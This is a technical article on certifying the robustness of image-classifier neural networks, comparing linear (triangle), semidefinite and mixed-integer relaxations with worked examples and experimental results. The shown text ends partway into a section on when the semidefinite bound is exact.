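# Semidefinite and Strong Mixed Integer Relaxations for Bounding Neural Network Outputs, and What They Cost

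## Bounding a network's outputs with a linear relaxation

A neural network image classifier scores every class and picks the one with the highest score. A change to the image that no person would notice can shift the scores enough to change the pick. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples, and defences against them have a poor record. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, describe one defence that attackers broke within five days and seven others from a single conference that one group broke.

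A neural network verifier computes an upper bound on the network's outputs over a whole set of inputs. This rules out every attack within that set, including attacks nobody has thought of. Computing the exact maximum is intractable in general, so most verifiers solve an easier problem, called a relaxation, whose answer may be too high but never too low. The standard relaxation consists of linear inequalities. In 2018, Raghunathan and colleagues proposed a semidefinite program, and Anderson and colleagues derived a relaxation from mixed integer programming. Both are tighter than the linear relaxation, and each reduces a particular source of its looseness.

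### The verification problem

The networks consist of layers of neurons. A neuron in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and adds a constant to get its pre-activation value v. It then applies ReLU(v) = max(v, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The neuron is active when v is positive and inactive otherwise. The last layer computes the class scores as weighted sums without applying ReLU.

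Whether a classifier is correct in general resists formal definition. As Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, remarks, anyone who could write down exactly when a picture shows a dog would probably not need the network. Robustness around one given picture is another matter. Take an input x̄ that the network classifies correctly and a radius ε, and let an attacker change every coordinate by at most ε. The permitted inputs then fill a box around x̄. For each wrong class, define the margin as the score of that class minus the score of the right one. The verification problem is:

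maximize margin(x) over all x with |xⱼ − x̄ⱼ| ≤ ε for every coordinate j.

If the maximum is negative for every wrong class, no input in the box changes the classification. With ten classes, there are nine problems per image. The exact maximum isn't needed, because any negative upper bound on it, called a certificate, proves that the maximum is negative.

### Why the exact answer is out of reach

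The objective is linear in the last layer's values and the box is a simple set, so the difficulty comes entirely from the ReLUs. Fixing which neurons are active makes the network a linear function and the problem a linear program, which standard software solves quickly, but N neurons have up to 2ᴺ activation patterns.

There is probably no fast general method for verifying bounds on a network's output, because such a method would also solve 3-SAT. This problem asks whether n true-or-false variables can be set so that m clauses all hold, where each clause is an "or" of three variables or their negations. It is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Any 3-SAT problem can be turned into a network with inputs x₁, …, xₙ between 0 and 1, which form a box of radius ½ around the point whose coordinates are all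 ½. The network has two neurons per variable, ReLU(2xᵢ − 1) and ReLU(1 − 2xᵢ). Their sum is |2xᵢ − 1|, which reaches its maximum of 1 only where xᵢ is 0 or 1. It also has one neuron per clause. For "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃" this neuron is ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − (1 − x₃)), which equals 1 if all three parts are false and 0 if at least one is true. The output is the sum of the variable neurons minus the sum of the clause neurons. It reaches n if and only if some assignment satisfies every clause, so determining whether the output stays below n solves the 3-SAT problem.

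This network has a single hidden layer of 2n + m neurons and one output, and *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves hardness for networks of that shape. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) shows that verifying robustness within a box is co-NP-complete. An adversarial example is a short proof that a network is not robust, but robustness has no comparably short proof in general unless NP and co-NP coincide. Having few inputs does not make the problem easy either. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) encodes all n truth values in the base-4 digits of one input number, with 1 for true and 3 for false, and the problem over such numbers is still NP-complete. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness by Li, Xie and Li, states that no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee certification of even a fixed fraction of the true robust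 radius unless P = NP.

The remaining option is to give up exactness on one side. A relaxation replaces the set of values that the network can produce with a larger set that is easier to search. The maximum over the larger set is at least the true maximum, so if it is negative, the true maximum is negative too, and the certificate is correct in exact arithmetic. Li and colleagues report that floating-point rounding has made some verifiers unsound in practice. A positive bound is inconclusive. The point that attains it may be a real adversarial example or a combination of values that no input produces, so the verifier can fail to certify a robust input. Such failures are rarer with tighter relaxations.

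### The triangle relaxation

Suppose a neuron's pre-activation value v is known to lie between L and U for every input in the box. In the first hidden layer, the exact limits are the value of v at the centre x̄ minus and plus ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For deeper layers, one can propagate intervals from layer to layer, or minimise and maximise v over a relaxation for each neuron.

If L is at least 0, the neuron is always active and its output z equals v. If U is at most 0, then z = 0. In both cases the neuron is stable and acts as a linear function, so nothing needs relaxing. The remaining case, L < 0 < U, is an unstable neuron. Plotted against v, its output runs flat from (L, 0) to (0, 0) and then climbs to (U, U). The smallest convex set that contains this bent line is the triangle with those three points as corners, and three inequalities describe it:

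- z ≥ 0
- z ≥ v
- z ≤ U(v − L)/(U − L)

The third is the line through the two outer corners. With L = −1 and U = 1, it is z ≤ (v + 1)/2. At v = 0 the neuron outputs 0, but the triangle allows any value from 0 to ½. In general, the error at v = 0 can be as large as −LU/(U − L), so wider limits make the triangle looser. Each layer's limits depend on the triangles in earlier layers, so the looseness builds up with depth.

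Writing these inequalities for every unstable neuron, together with the equations that define each v, turns the verification problem into a linear program. It needs at most two variables per hidden neuron, v and z, with one equation and three inequalities. The limits L ≤ v ≤ U need no separate lines, since the triangle already implies them. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, accordingly describe it as a small program, with variables and constraints that grow linearly in the number of neurons. (The equation for a single v may still involve every neuron of the previous layer.)

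### A network with two neurons

Raghunathan and colleagues use a tiny network to compare relaxations, and it is small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −ε and ε, and two hidden neurons:

z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), maximize z₁ + z₂.

The true maximum over the four activity patterns is 2ε. The sum is 2x₁ when both neurons are active, x₁ + x₂ when only the first is active, x₁ − x₂ when only the second is active, and 0 when neither is. None of these exceeds 2ε, and the sum equals 2ε at x₁ = ε, x₂ = 0.

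Both pre-activation values range from −2ε to 2ε, so the triangle relaxation gives the upper bounds z₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + ε and z₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + ε. Adding these gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ x₁ + 2ε ≤ 3ε. The relaxation reaches 3ε at x₁ = ε, x₂ = 0, where it permits z₁ = z₂ = 1.5ε but the real network has z₁ = z₂ = ε. The linear bound is therefore 50% above the true maximum of 2ε.

An error of this size can prevent a robust input from being certified. If the margin were z₁ + z₂ − 2.5ε, its true maximum would be −0.5ε and the input would be robust, but the linear relaxation would give an upper bound of +0.5ε, which is too high to prove this.

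### Bound propagation

Linear programs of this kind are easy to solve in theory but slow at scale, especially when a verifier solves two for every neuron, one for its upper limit and one for its lower limit. According to Li and colleagues, the full procedure takes several hours to several days per image on a typical network for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs.

Bound propagation needs no solver. It keeps the upper line of each triangle but replaces the two lower inequalities with a single line z ≥ av, where the slope a is between 0 and 1. The objective is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. The method replaces each output with its upper line if its weight is positive and its lower line if its weight is negative. This gives a linear expression in that layer's pre-activation values, and hence in the previous layer's outputs, so the same substitution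 can be repeated back to the input. The final expression is a₁x₁ + … + a_dx_d + b, whose maximum over the box is its value at the centre plus ε(|a₁| + … + |a_d|). Each layer's limits require a separate backward pass, so the running time grows with the square of the depth.

The well-known methods differ mainly in the slope of the lower line. Fast-Lin and DeepZ make it parallel to the upper line. CROWN and DeepPoly choose the slope separately for each neuron to keep the area between the two lines small, which gives better bounds. Interval bound propagation takes even less computation because it drops the lines and passes on only a lowest and a highest value per neuron.

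In the two-neuron network, both outputs have positive weight, so bound propagation uses the same two upper lines that gave 3ε above and matches the linear program's bound. Intervals alone give 2ε for each neuron and 4ε for the sum. Propagation and the linear program differ where weights are negative, because the program can use z ≥ 0 and z ≥ v together while propagation uses only one of them. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues describe propagation methods as the triangle program with some inequalities dropped to make it easy to solve. Propagation's bounds can therefore equal the program's but never be tighter. According to Li and colleagues, these methods are fast enough for networks of around 100,000 neurons.

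### Branch and bound

A verifier can also use a relaxation as one part of an exact search. It first bounds the whole problem. If that bound is inconclusive, the verifier picks an unstable neuron, splits the problem into two cases, one with v ≥ 0 and z = v and the other with v ≤ 0 and z = 0, and bounds each. It splits any undecided case again. Once every neuron's state is fixed, only linear constraints remain and the answer is exact. In the two-neuron network, splitting only the first neuron does not improve the bound, because the relaxation still allows 3ε in the active case, at x₁ = x₂ = ε. Splitting both neurons gives four linear programs whose largest value is 2ε. The number of cases can double with every split, so the worst case is exponential, and a tighter relaxation helps by settling cases earlier. Li and colleagues report that such searches handle up to about 10,000 neurons in networks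 with ordinary training, and about 100,000 in networks trained to be easier to verify.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Fast verifiers lose tightness through both the triangle relaxation itself and the shortcuts they take when using it. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) set out to measure how much removing the shortcuts alone could improve a verifier.

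Salman and colleagues' framework covers every method that encloses each activation function separately between a convex lower and a concave upper bound, given limits on its pre-activation value. It includes all the propagation methods above and a family of dual methods, which attach a penalty to each violated network equation and then look for the penalties that give the best bound. Some dual methods penalize violations of the original ReLU equations rather than the relaxed ones. Salman and colleagues proved that the best bound such a method can reach is still only the optimum of the best layer-by-layer relaxation, which for ReLU networks is the triangle program.

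They then computed that optimum by solving linear programs for the upper and lower limits of every hidden neuron, layer by layer, and then one program for each wrong class. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes. For comparison, they ran the greedy dual method of Wong and Kolter, which belongs to the bound propagation family, and an exact mixed integer solver with a one-hour time limit. They also ran projected gradient descent (PGD), a strong attack that searches the box for real adversarial examples.

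The quantity of interest is the robust error, the share of test images for which some input in the box leads to a wrong answer. Attacks bound it from below and certificates bound it from above. These are some of the results of Salman and colleagues for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, on the handwritten digits of the MNIST collection:

| Training | ε | Error found by PGD | Range proven by the exact solver | Upper bound, triangle program | Upper bound, greedy method |
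|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| on adversarial examples | 0.03 | 4.17% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| on adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| against the linear relaxation | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

Solving the program exactly improves on the greedy method by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points in the first three rows, but a much larger gap remains between the certificate and the PGD error. That gap overstates the looseness of the relaxation, because an attack can miss adversarial examples, but the exact solver removes most of this uncertainty. In the third row, it shows that the true error is at most 34.37%, so at least 27 points of the certified 61.59% come from the looseness of the relaxation.

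A second experiment measured the largest radius that each method could certify. On MNIST, for networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the certified radius was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the radius at which PGD succeeded; on CIFAR-10 it was 1.5 to 2 times smaller. The experiment used only ten images per dataset because solving the programs took so much computation. The comparison here is also with PGD alone, so part of the gap may exist because PGD missed smaller adversarial perturbations.

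The exception is the last row of the table, where the network was trained to minimize the linear bound itself and the bound is within three points of the true value. Salman and colleagues concede that the barrier need not be a problem for someone who can choose how to train the network, and they point out that training with even interval bounds has produced networks with excellent certified accuracy. The barrier still matters to anyone who has to verify a network as given.

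Rewriting the network does not always help. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) cites a result of Baader and colleagues that the triangle relaxation cannot exactly bound any ReLU network that computes the maximum of two numbers. Bollig gives one such network, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂). When both inputs are between −1 and 1, its largest value is 1, but the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 2.

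### Two ways past it

The triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU as a function of its one input. A tighter relaxation has to use more than that input, and Salman and colleagues name two existing relaxations outside their framework that do.

One approach is to reason about several neurons jointly. For a fixed input to the two-neuron network, the triangle program lets z₁ and z₂ vary independently, each over its own interval, although both depend on the same x₁ and x₂. The semidefinite relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues constrains z₁ and z₂ jointly. But Mao and colleagues prove that even the tightest convex description of each whole layer, applied one layer at a time, can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount. In their example, two hidden neurons can take the values (2, 0) and (0, 2) but never (1, 1). Any convex set that contains the first two points must also contain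 (1, 1), because it lies halfway between them. The later layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is 0 at (1, 1) but at least 1 at every point the network can reach. The bounds become exact if one splits the input box into suitable pieces, or adds suitable neurons that leave the network's function unchanged.

The other approach stays with a single neuron but considers its whole input vector. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues trace the triangle's weakness to its use of the pre-activation variable, which records only the weighted sum of the inputs. In the two-neuron network, x = (ε, 0) and x = (ε/2, ε/2) both give the first neuron a pre-activation value of ε, so the triangle permits z₁ = 1.5ε at both. Every convex relaxation of the neuron must allow this value at the second input, because it is a weighted average of the neuron's true values at two corners, with weight 3/4 on (ε, ε), where z₁ =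 2ε, and 1/4 on (−ε, −ε), where z₁ = 0. At the first input, an average can only use points with x₁ = ε, where the pre-activation is never negative, so it always gives z₁ = ε. A convex description over both inputs can therefore exclude 1.5ε there, though for a neuron with many inputs it may take exponentially many inequalities.

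## The semidefinite relaxation of Raghunathan et al.

A semidefinite program maximises a linear function of the entries of a symmetric matrix, subject to linear constraints on those entries and the requirement that the matrix be positive semidefinite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues. The feasible set is convex, and interior-point methods solve such programs in polynomial time. Raghunathan and colleagues obtain such a program by writing the whole verification problem in linear and quadratic terms and then dropping the one condition that makes it hard.

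### ReLU and the box as quadratic constraints

The equation z = max(v, 0) holds exactly when three simpler conditions hold:

- z ≥ 0
- z ≥ v
- z(z − v) = 0

The last condition requires z to be 0 or v, and the two inequalities make z the larger of the two. The triangle relaxation keeps the two inequalities but replaces the product condition with a straight line.

The limits on an input can also be written as a quadratic constraint. A number x lies between l and u exactly when (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0, which expands to x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu. For the input box, l = x̄ − ε and u = x̄ + ε. The constraint l ≤ x ≤ u is already linear, but the quadratic version limits the size of x², and most of the relaxation's strength depends on that limit.

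So far the problem is the original one in different notation, and it is exactly as hard.

### Products as separate variables

For a single neuron with one input, so that v = x, take the vector (1, x, z) and multiply it by its own transpose. The result is a 3 × 3 matrix P of products:

```
1    x    z
x    x²   xz
z    xz   z²
```

P[x] denotes the entry in the position of x, P[xz] the entry in the position of xz, and so on. Every constraint is now linear in these entries. The ReLU conditions become P[z] ≥ 0, P[z] ≥ P[x] and P[z²] = P[xz], and the box becomes P[x²] ≤ (l + u)P[x] − lu.

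The entry P[x²] equals the square of P[x] because P is the outer product of a vector with itself. In an arbitrary symmetric matrix, the two would be unrelated. A matrix with a 1 in the top left corner is such an outer product exactly when it is positive semidefinite and has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of the first. The rank condition is now the only source of difficulty, so Raghunathan and colleagues drop it and keep positive semidefiniteness. This standard technique is called Shor's relaxation, and Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)^2*, call the result the canonical SDP for verification.

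Without the rank condition the feasible set is convex, because the average of two positive semidefinite matrices is again positive semidefinite. The average of two rank-one matrices usually has rank two. Take a neuron whose input lies between −1 and 1. At x = 1 its vector is (1, 1, 1), and at x = −1 it is (1, −1, 0). The average of the two outer products is

```
1     0     0.5
0     1     0.5
0.5   0.5   0.5
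```

This matrix satisfies every constraint, although it pairs the input 0 with the output ½, which no real neuron does.

The entries of any positive semidefinite matrix P with a 1 in the corner are the means, mean squares and mean product of some random variables x and z. The semidefinite program therefore requires the ReLU and box conditions to hold only on average. Brown, Schmerling and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming*, explain that the relaxation is loose because P is a sum of rank-one terms, and a constraint can hold for the sum even when it fails for the individual terms.

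The relaxation preserves part of the link between P[x] and P[x²]. Positive semidefiniteness implies P[x²] ≥ P[x]², since a mean square is never smaller than the square of the mean. Together with the quadratic box constraint, this inequality keeps P[x] between l and u.

### The program for one layer and for many

For a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of m neurons, the vector is (1, x₁, …, x_d, z₁, …, z_m), and P has one row and one column for each entry. Let Wᵢⱼ be the weight from input j to neuron i, bᵢ the constant that the neuron adds, and cᵢ the weight of neuron i in the margin. The program is:

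maximize Σᵢ cᵢ P[zᵢ] over symmetric matrices P with

- P[zᵢ] ≥ 0 and P[zᵢ] ≥ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ P[xⱼ] + bᵢ for every neuron i
- P[zᵢ²] = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ P[xⱼzᵢ] + bᵢ P[zᵢ] for every neuron i
- P[xⱼ²] ≤ (lⱼ + uⱼ) P[xⱼ] − lⱼuⱼ for every input j
- P[1] = 1 and P positive semidefinite

Raghunathan and colleagues omit the constants bᵢ from their formulas but include them in their experiments. Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) write out the constants in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*. Every real input in the box produces a rank-one matrix that satisfies all these constraints and gives the true value of the objective, so the program's maximum is a valid upper bound.

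The same method works for deeper networks. The vector then contains the input and the outputs of all hidden layers, and the first two lines of constraints link each layer to the one before it. A single matrix still covers the whole network and has an entry for the product of any two neurons, even in distant layers. The number of entries grows with the square of the number of neurons.

The third line also applies to hidden layers, since the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. If an unstable neuron's pre-activation is at most U, its output lies between 0 and U, and the quadratic constraint becomes P[z²] ≤ U·P[z]. Raghunathan and colleagues obtain these limits by interval arithmetic. Without them, the program would still give a finite, valid bound, because the limits on the input restrict all later layers, but the bound would be looser.

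### Entries as dot products

A positive semidefinite matrix has another description, which makes the relaxation's behaviour easier to see. One can always assign a vector to each row so that every entry of P is the dot product of its row's vector and its column's vector. For a single neuron, these are three vectors **e**, **x** and **z**:

- P[1] = 1 makes **e** a unit vector.
- P[x] = **e**·**x** and P[z] = **e**·**z**, so the numbers x and z are the coordinates of the two vectors along **e**.
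- P[x²] and P[z²] are the squared lengths |**x**|² and |**z**|², and P[xz] = **x**·**z**.

If P has rank one, all three vectors lie on one line, and |**x**| equals the absolute value of x. Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, describes the relaxation as letting the vectors point in arbitrary directions. It is tight only when the vectors lie on one line in every optimal solution.

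The product condition P[z²] = P[xz] becomes **z**·(**z** − **x**) = 0, so **z** is perpendicular to **z** − **x**. By Thales' theorem, the points with this property form a sphere whose diameter runs from the origin to **x**, with centre **x**/2 and radius |**x**|/2. The two linear conditions restrict **z** to the part of the sphere where its coordinate along **e** is at least 0 and at least x.

The highest point of the sphere in the direction **e** has the coordinate of the centre plus the radius, so

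z ≤ (x + |**x**|)/2.

The exact function has almost the same formula, because ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2. The semidefinite relaxation replaces |x| with |**x**|, the length of the vector **x**, which can be greater. The possible error is half the difference between the two. For a given x, the length increases with the angle between **x** and **e**. Any constraint that keeps P[x²] small therefore tightens the relaxation, which is why the quadratic form of the box matters.

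### One neuron: never tighter than the triangle

For a single neuron with input between l and u, the box constraint gives |**x**|² ≤ (l + u)x − lu. Inserting the largest permitted length into the sphere bound gives

z ≤ (x + √((l + u)x − lu))/2.

The relaxation reaches this value for every x in the range, so the formula describes its upper boundary exactly. The boundary is a concave curve through (l, 0) and (u, u), the end points of the triangle's upper line. A concave curve never falls below the line between two of its points, so for one neuron with one input the semidefinite relaxation is never tighter than the triangle.

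| Limits l, u | Input x | True output | Triangle allows up to | SDP allows up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1, 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.866 |
| −4, 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 1.04 |

With l = −u, the term (l + u)x vanishes, the curve becomes a straight line, and the two relaxations agree. With l = −1 and u = 3, the SDP is looser at every point between the ends. In the last row, the neuron's output can never exceed 1, but the SDP allows 1.04, so plain interval arithmetic gives a better bound. This happens whenever the lower limit is more than three times as far from zero as the upper one. Later authors fixed this by adding the triangle relaxation's inequality to the program.

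### The two-neuron network

The SDP improves on the triangle relaxation when neurons share several inputs. In the two-neuron network, z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −ε and ε. The true maximum of z₁ + z₂ is 2ε, and the triangle relaxation gives 3ε. Raghunathan and colleagues show in a plot that the SDP bound is less than 3ε, and the sphere picture yields the bound's exact value.

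The two inputs have vectors **x**₁ and **x**₂. Since l + u = 0 and −lu = ε², the box constraints say that neither vector is longer than ε. The pre-activation values have the vectors **x**₁ + **x**₂ and **x**₁ − **x**₂. Adding the sphere bounds of the two neurons gives

z₁ + z₂ ≤ x₁ + (|**x**₁ + **x**₂| + |**x**₁ − **x**₂|)/2.

Each of the two lengths on the right can be as large as 2ε. If both could reach 2ε at once, the bound would be x₁ + 2ε, hence 3ε, the same as the triangle's. But the sum has length 2ε only if the two vectors coincide, and the difference has length 2ε only if they point in opposite directions. The parallelogram law gives the exact trade-off:

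|**x**₁ + **x**₂|² + |**x**₁ − **x**₂|² = 2|**x**₁|² + 2|**x**₂|² ≤ 4ε².

Two positive numbers whose squares add up to 4ε² have a sum of at most 2√2·ε. The SDP's bound is therefore at most ε + √2·ε = (1 + √2)ε, about 2.41ε. It reaches this value when **x**₁ = ε**e** and **x**₂ has length ε and is perpendicular to **e**. The gain comes from the limits on P[x₁²] and P[x₂²], since the squares of both pre-activation values depend on these same two entries.

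The SDP gives an upper bound of about −0.09ε on the margin z₁ + z₂ − 2.5ε, which proves that the margin is negative. The triangle relaxation could not prove this.

The remaining error of 0.41ε is easy to trace by reading the optimal matrix as a table of averages. In it, x₁ is always ε, and x₂ is ε or −ε with equal probability. The first neuron then behaves as follows:

| | x₂ = ε | x₂ = −ε | Average |
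|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation value v₁ | 2ε | 0 | ε |
| Real output | 2ε | 0 | ε |
| z₁ in the SDP's solution | 1.71ε | 0.71ε | 1.21ε |
| z₁(z₁ − v₁) | −0.5ε² | +0.5ε² | 0 |

In both cases z₁ is wrong, and for x₂ = ε it is below v₁. The program constrains only the average of the product condition, and the errors cancel in that average. The second neuron has the same values with the two columns swapped.

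Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the gain to reasoning about neurons jointly. They illustrate this at the fixed input x₁ = x₂ = ε/2, where the triangle relaxation allows z₁ = 1.5ε while z₂ takes any value from 0 to ε. In the SDP, z₁ = 1.5ε requires |**x**₁ + **x**₂| = 2ε. By the parallelogram law, **x**₁ − **x**₂ is then zero, so z₂ = 0.

Joint reasoning explains only part of the improvement. Suppose each neuron had a separate matrix, one for (1, x₁, x₂, z₁) and one for (1, x₁, x₂, z₂), sharing only the values of x₁ and x₂. The components of **x**₁ and **x**₂ perpendicular to **e** could then point the same way in the first matrix and opposite ways in the second. The best bound would be (3√3/2)ε, about 2.60ε, at x₁ = (√3/2)ε and x₂ = 0. So roughly two thirds of the improvement over 3ε comes from treating each neuron as a function of its whole input vector rather than of its weighted sum,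 and the rest comes from putting both neurons into one matrix.

### Random weights: a gap that grows with the network

Proposition 1 of Raghunathan et al. extends the two-neuron comparison to networks of any size with one hidden layer. The network has d inputs and m hidden neurons, each weight is drawn at random from −1 and +1, and the goal is to maximise the sum of all the outputs over the box with centre 0 and ε = 1. The triangle relaxation always gives a bound of at least md/2. With probability at least 1 − exp(−(d + m)), the SDP gives a bound of at most a constant times m√d + d√m.

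Each neuron's pre-activation value ranges from −d to d, so at x = 0 the triangle relaxation allows each of the m neurons to output d/2, for a total of md/2.

For the second half, consider the vectors again. The box constraints limit every input vector **x**ⱼ to length 1. Neuron i has the pre-activation vector **v**ᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ**x**ⱼ, and **z**ᵢ lies on the sphere whose diameter runs from the origin to **v**ᵢ, so **z**ᵢ is no longer than **v**ᵢ. The objective is therefore at most the sum of the lengths |**v**ᵢ|. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most √m times the square root of Σᵢ|**v**ᵢ|². Let ‖W‖ be the largest factor by which the weight matrix can stretch a vector. Then Σᵢ|**v**ᵢ|² is at most ‖W‖² times Σⱼ|**x**ⱼ|², which is at most ‖W‖²d. Altogether,

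SDP bound ≤ √m · √d · ‖W‖.

A standard result on random matrices says that ‖W‖ is at most a constant times √m + √d with overwhelming probability. Multiplying out gives m√d + d√m. (Raghunathan and colleagues' own proof bounds the same quantities through traces of blocks of P.)

A single **v**ᵢ can have length d, but only if all the input vectors line up with the signs in row i of the weight matrix. Rows with different signs need different alignments. The triangle relaxation lets every neuron have its own worst case, whereas in the SDP all neurons share one set of input vectors.

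For large random sign matrices, ‖W‖ is close to √m + √d. With 100 inputs and 100 neurons, the triangle relaxation gives a bound of at least 5,000, and the SDP gives one of at most about 2,000. With 10,000 of each, the triangle bound is at least 50 million and the SDP bound is at most about 2 million. The ratio of the triangle bound to the SDP bound grows like the square root of the smaller of m and d.

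The true maximum is of the same order as the SDP bound. Choosing each input's sign to match the sum of its weights gives about 0.8·d√m, and choosing the signs at random gives about 0.4·m√d on average. So the SDP is wrong by at most a constant factor however large these networks become, while the triangle relaxation's error factor has no limit. However, the setting favours the SDP, because every neuron is unstable, with bounds symmetric about zero, and every output counts positively towards the objective. Trained networks have stable neurons and output weights of both signs, and the proposition does not cover them.

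### The earlier semidefinite bound

A few months earlier, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) had published a different semidefinite program in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, and the two are easy to confuse. The earlier program bounds the gradient of the margin rather than the margin itself. Moving from x̄ to any other point in the box changes the margin by at most ε times the largest ℓ1 norm of the gradient in the box. In a network with one hidden layer, the gradient depends on the input only through which neurons are active. The method lets each neuron's slope take any value between 0 and 1, including combinations of slopes that no input produces.

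The remaining quadratic problem is similar to MAXCUT, the problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups with the most edges between them. Goemans and Williamson's semidefinite relaxation of MAXCUT also applies here. The resulting matrix has rows for the neurons' slopes and the signs of the input changes, while the later relaxation's matrix has rows for the inputs and the neurons' outputs.

The earlier semidefinite program depends on the network's weights but not on the image, so Raghunathan and colleagues solved it only once for each pair of classes. Each program took roughly 10 minutes, and a whole network took 8 hours. Computing a bound for any image then takes almost no further computation. The dual form requires computing only the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, so they could also minimise the bound during training. But the method works only for networks with a single hidden layer,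 and it assumes the worst-case slopes everywhere.

On the two-neuron network both programs happen to give (1 + √2)ε, but they differ when neurons are stable. For a single neuron with input between −3 and −1, the true output is always 0. The gradient method gives an upper bound of 1, because it starts from 0 at the centre and adds the full radius of 1, while the later relaxation gives an upper bound of 0.125. Even that error can be avoided by removing the neuron before building the program. Ueda and colleagues, for instance, do this for every neuron they can identify as inactive.

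### The experiments of 2018

Raghunathan and colleagues tested the relaxation at ε = 0.1 on three MNIST networks, none of which had been trained with this relaxation in mind. Grad-NN has one hidden layer of 500 neurons and was trained to keep the earlier gradient bound small. LP-NN has the same shape and was trained against the linear relaxation using Wong and Kolter's method. PGD-NN has three hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons and was trained on adversarial examples from the PGD attack, which provides no certificate.

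For each network they took the same 1,000 random test images and counted those that each method failed to certify. The first row of the table gives the error that PGD found:

| | Grad-NN | LP-NN | PGD-NN |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD attack (lower bound) | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| Linear relaxation | 97% | 22% | 100% |
| Earlier gradient bound | 35% | 93% | not applicable |

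The linear relaxation and the gradient bound are each useful only on the network trained for them. The semidefinite relaxation is useful on all three networks, and on LP-NN it is slightly better than the linear relaxation, which that network was trained against. The fraction of hidden neurons that switch between active and inactive partly explains the linear relaxation's results, because the triangle is exact for neurons that don't switch. On a typical input, 20% of the hidden neurons in LP-NN switch, compared with 75% in Grad-NN.

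The Grad-NN column compares the two relaxations most directly. With one hidden layer, interval arithmetic gives exact limits on every pre-activation value, so the drop from 97% to 20% comes from the relaxation alone. The 100% for PGD-NN is harder to interpret because, to treat both methods alike, Raghunathan and colleagues gave the linear program the same interval limits as the SDP, and these limits become loose after several layers. Salman and colleagues used limits from linear programs and got 61.59% at the same ε for another network trained on adversarial examples, so part of the 82-point difference on PGD-NN probably comes from the loose interval limits.

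On PGD-NN the true error lies between 9% and 18%. To see which end is more plausible, Raghunathan and colleagues looked at how close PGD came to changing each classification. After the attack, the correct class still led by an average of 4.5 for the certified images, but only 1.2 for the uncertified ones. Many of the uncertified images were close to misclassification, so a stronger attack might succeed on some of them.

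The SDP needed the limits on hidden neurons in these tests, and without them it left more than 90% of images uncertified. Ueda and colleagues, however, argue that later work inherited these constraints without solid reasons, and they report that the constraints bring no benefit and can make the program numerically harder to solve. Their limits came from a bound propagation method rather than from intervals, and their main tests used deeper networks with only 20 neurons per layer, so the two findings concern different settings.

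Working at the same time with an exact mixed integer solver, Tjeng and Tedrake proved an error of at most 30% for Grad-NN, compared with 20% using the SDP. An exact method that finishes on every image cannot do worse than a relaxation, so some of their searches presumably ran out of time. They also certified convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position of the image. For networks of this kind trained in the same ways as LP-NN and PGD-NN, they certified errors of only 4.4% and 7.2%. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute these lower errors to the architecture. Their relaxation applies to convolutional networks in principle, since a convolution is equivalent to an ordinary layer with many zero weights, but the resulting program was too large for the solvers then available.

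The semidefinite program was slow even on the small networks. With the commercial solver MOSEK on a four-core processor, it took about 25 minutes per image, while the linear program took about 5. At 25 minutes per image, certifying the 1,000 test images for one network takes a single machine more than 17 days.

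## When the semidefinite relaxation is exact, when it is loose, and what tightens it

In the two-neuron network, the semidefinite bound is 2.41ε and the true maximum is 2ε. For a larger network, nobody knows the true maximum in advance, but the optimal matrix can show that the bound is exact.

### Reading an attack from the matrix

If the optimal matrix P has rank one, it satisfies the only condition that the relaxation dropped. Its first row (1, x*, z*) then contains an input x* in the box and the values z* that the network computes from it. The bound equals the margin at x*, so x* is the worst input in the box. If that margin is positive, x* is an adversarial example, obtained without further computation.

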